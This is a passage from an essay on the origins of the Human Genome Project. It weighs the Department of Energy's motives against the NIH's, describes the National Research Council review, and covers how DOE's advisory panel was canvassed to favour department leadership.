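The NIH got its first dedicated genome money, $17.2 million, in December 1987. Cook-Deegan thinks the NIH would have moved more slowly without the department's challenge, so it seems to have expanded to defend its territory, though it was in no danger. The Senate voted 88 to 1 for a bill to coordinate the work, and in 1988 the two agencies signed an agreement to cooperate, partly to stop Congress from imposing a structure on them.

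The department lost the lead it had wanted. *DOE's Genome Project Comes of Age* reported that by 1991 the NIH had $87 million of the project's $135 million. But the department stayed in the field and founded the Joint Genome Institute in 1997. The institute later turned to the genomes of organisms that matter for energy and the carbon cycle.

That persistence would be better evidence of conviction if the department had kept going without funds, but funding had been growing. Anderson's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* reported, three years after the project was first proposed, that the Bush administration was asking for $128 million in total, up from $53 million. This case therefore cannot show what the department would have done if support had fallen.

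The documents show that DeLisi, an official inside the department, started its programme and wanted a new mission for its laboratories. They also show that related research already existed and that Congress approved the plan later. Government control is therefore a poor explanation of how the programme began, though a good one of how it survived. The evidence supports a search for standing and relevance much better than a fear of closure. It is unclear how DeLisi weighed the laboratories' interests against the value of the genome. He seems to have believed in both, and no memo that Cook-Deegan describes shows which he would have chosen if they had conflicted.

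### Motive and merit

Even clear proof of self-interest would not have shown that the project was a bad idea, because its soundness depended on the science, not on who first had a use for it. The microbiologist Bernard Davis complained that the project had come from an administrator in the Energy Department, and not from geneticists with a pressing need or from the NIH. That origin is a fair reason to ask for an independent review.

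The National Research Council, the working arm of the American science academies, carried out such a review. Its committee included known sceptics, and the biologist Walter Gilbert resigned from it when he announced plans for a company to sequence the genome. Maynard Olson, who took his place, explains in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* that the Council's reports carry weight because members are unpaid and drafts go through several stages of review. In 1988 the committee backed a project costing $200 million a year, which differed from DeLisi's by starting with maps, leaving sequencing until later and including other organisms.

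Many good scientists were wrong about what was possible. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* recalls that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore expected sequencing to take 100 years. The agencies declared the project complete in 2003, with about 92 percent of the genome covered. The department's motives for starting the project and the project's success have to be judged separately, because neither is evidence about the other. Cook-Deegan doubts that anyone can determine whether the money would have done more good in small grants.

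Motive still matters, because it suggests where advice may be biased. The department's own panel of 14 scientists recommended the project and said the department should lead it. The panel had not discussed leadership at its final meeting, but its chairman and a colleague afterwards canvassed the members for wording that favoured the department. At least seven of the 14 had reservations but agreed because the NIH seemed to be doing nothing and they wanted somebody to start.
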